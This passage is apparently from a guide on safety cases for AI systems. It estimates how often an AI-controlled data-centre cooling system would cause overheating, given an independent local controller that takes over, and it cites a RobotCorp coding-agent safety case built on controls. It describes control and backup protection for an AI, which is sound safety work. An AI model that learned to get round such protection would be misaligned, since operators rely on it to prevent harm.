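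| The room takes seven minutes to overheat without cooling | Measured warming rate | Staff have installed denser racks |
| The local controller fails to take over in time less than once in 100 attempts | 300 clean takeover tests | Its valve has slowed with age, or it shares a sensor with the AI |
| The AI makes a takeover necessary less than once in 10,000 decisions | 30,000 decisions without one, including hot days | The model or the plant has changed |

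The last two claims combine to give one overheating in at least a million decisions:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

At 105,120 decisions a year, that is about once in nine and a half years. Demonstrating the same rate by watching the whole system would take three million decisions without a failure, or more than 28 years. Testing the AI and its protection separately takes a few months. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the takeover works as well after an AI mistake as it did in the tests, so a sensor shared by the AI and its protection casts doubt on the result. Each rate is a 95% confidence bound, so the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%, before allowing for correlated decisions.

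This calculation covers only overheating that the AI causes. Ordinary equipment failures add to the risk, and the operator may well want a stricter target than once in nine years. Making the protection more reliable is usually the easiest way to meet a stricter target, because the protection can be tested quickly and the results remain valid when the AI model is replaced.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example of a demanding main claim. The claim is that a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. For a cooling AI that makes a decision every five minutes, that limit would allow about one harmful decision in 260 million, a rate far too low for any trial to demonstrate.

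According to the RobotCorp case, the company would be able to argue that the agent is safe to deploy once it has built and tested the specified controls, but not yet. That is enough to decide whether to fund the work. A data centre operator could use a draft case in the same way to decide whether to buy a system. If the evidence column is empty for any claim, the operator would need to test that claim or grant the system less authority.
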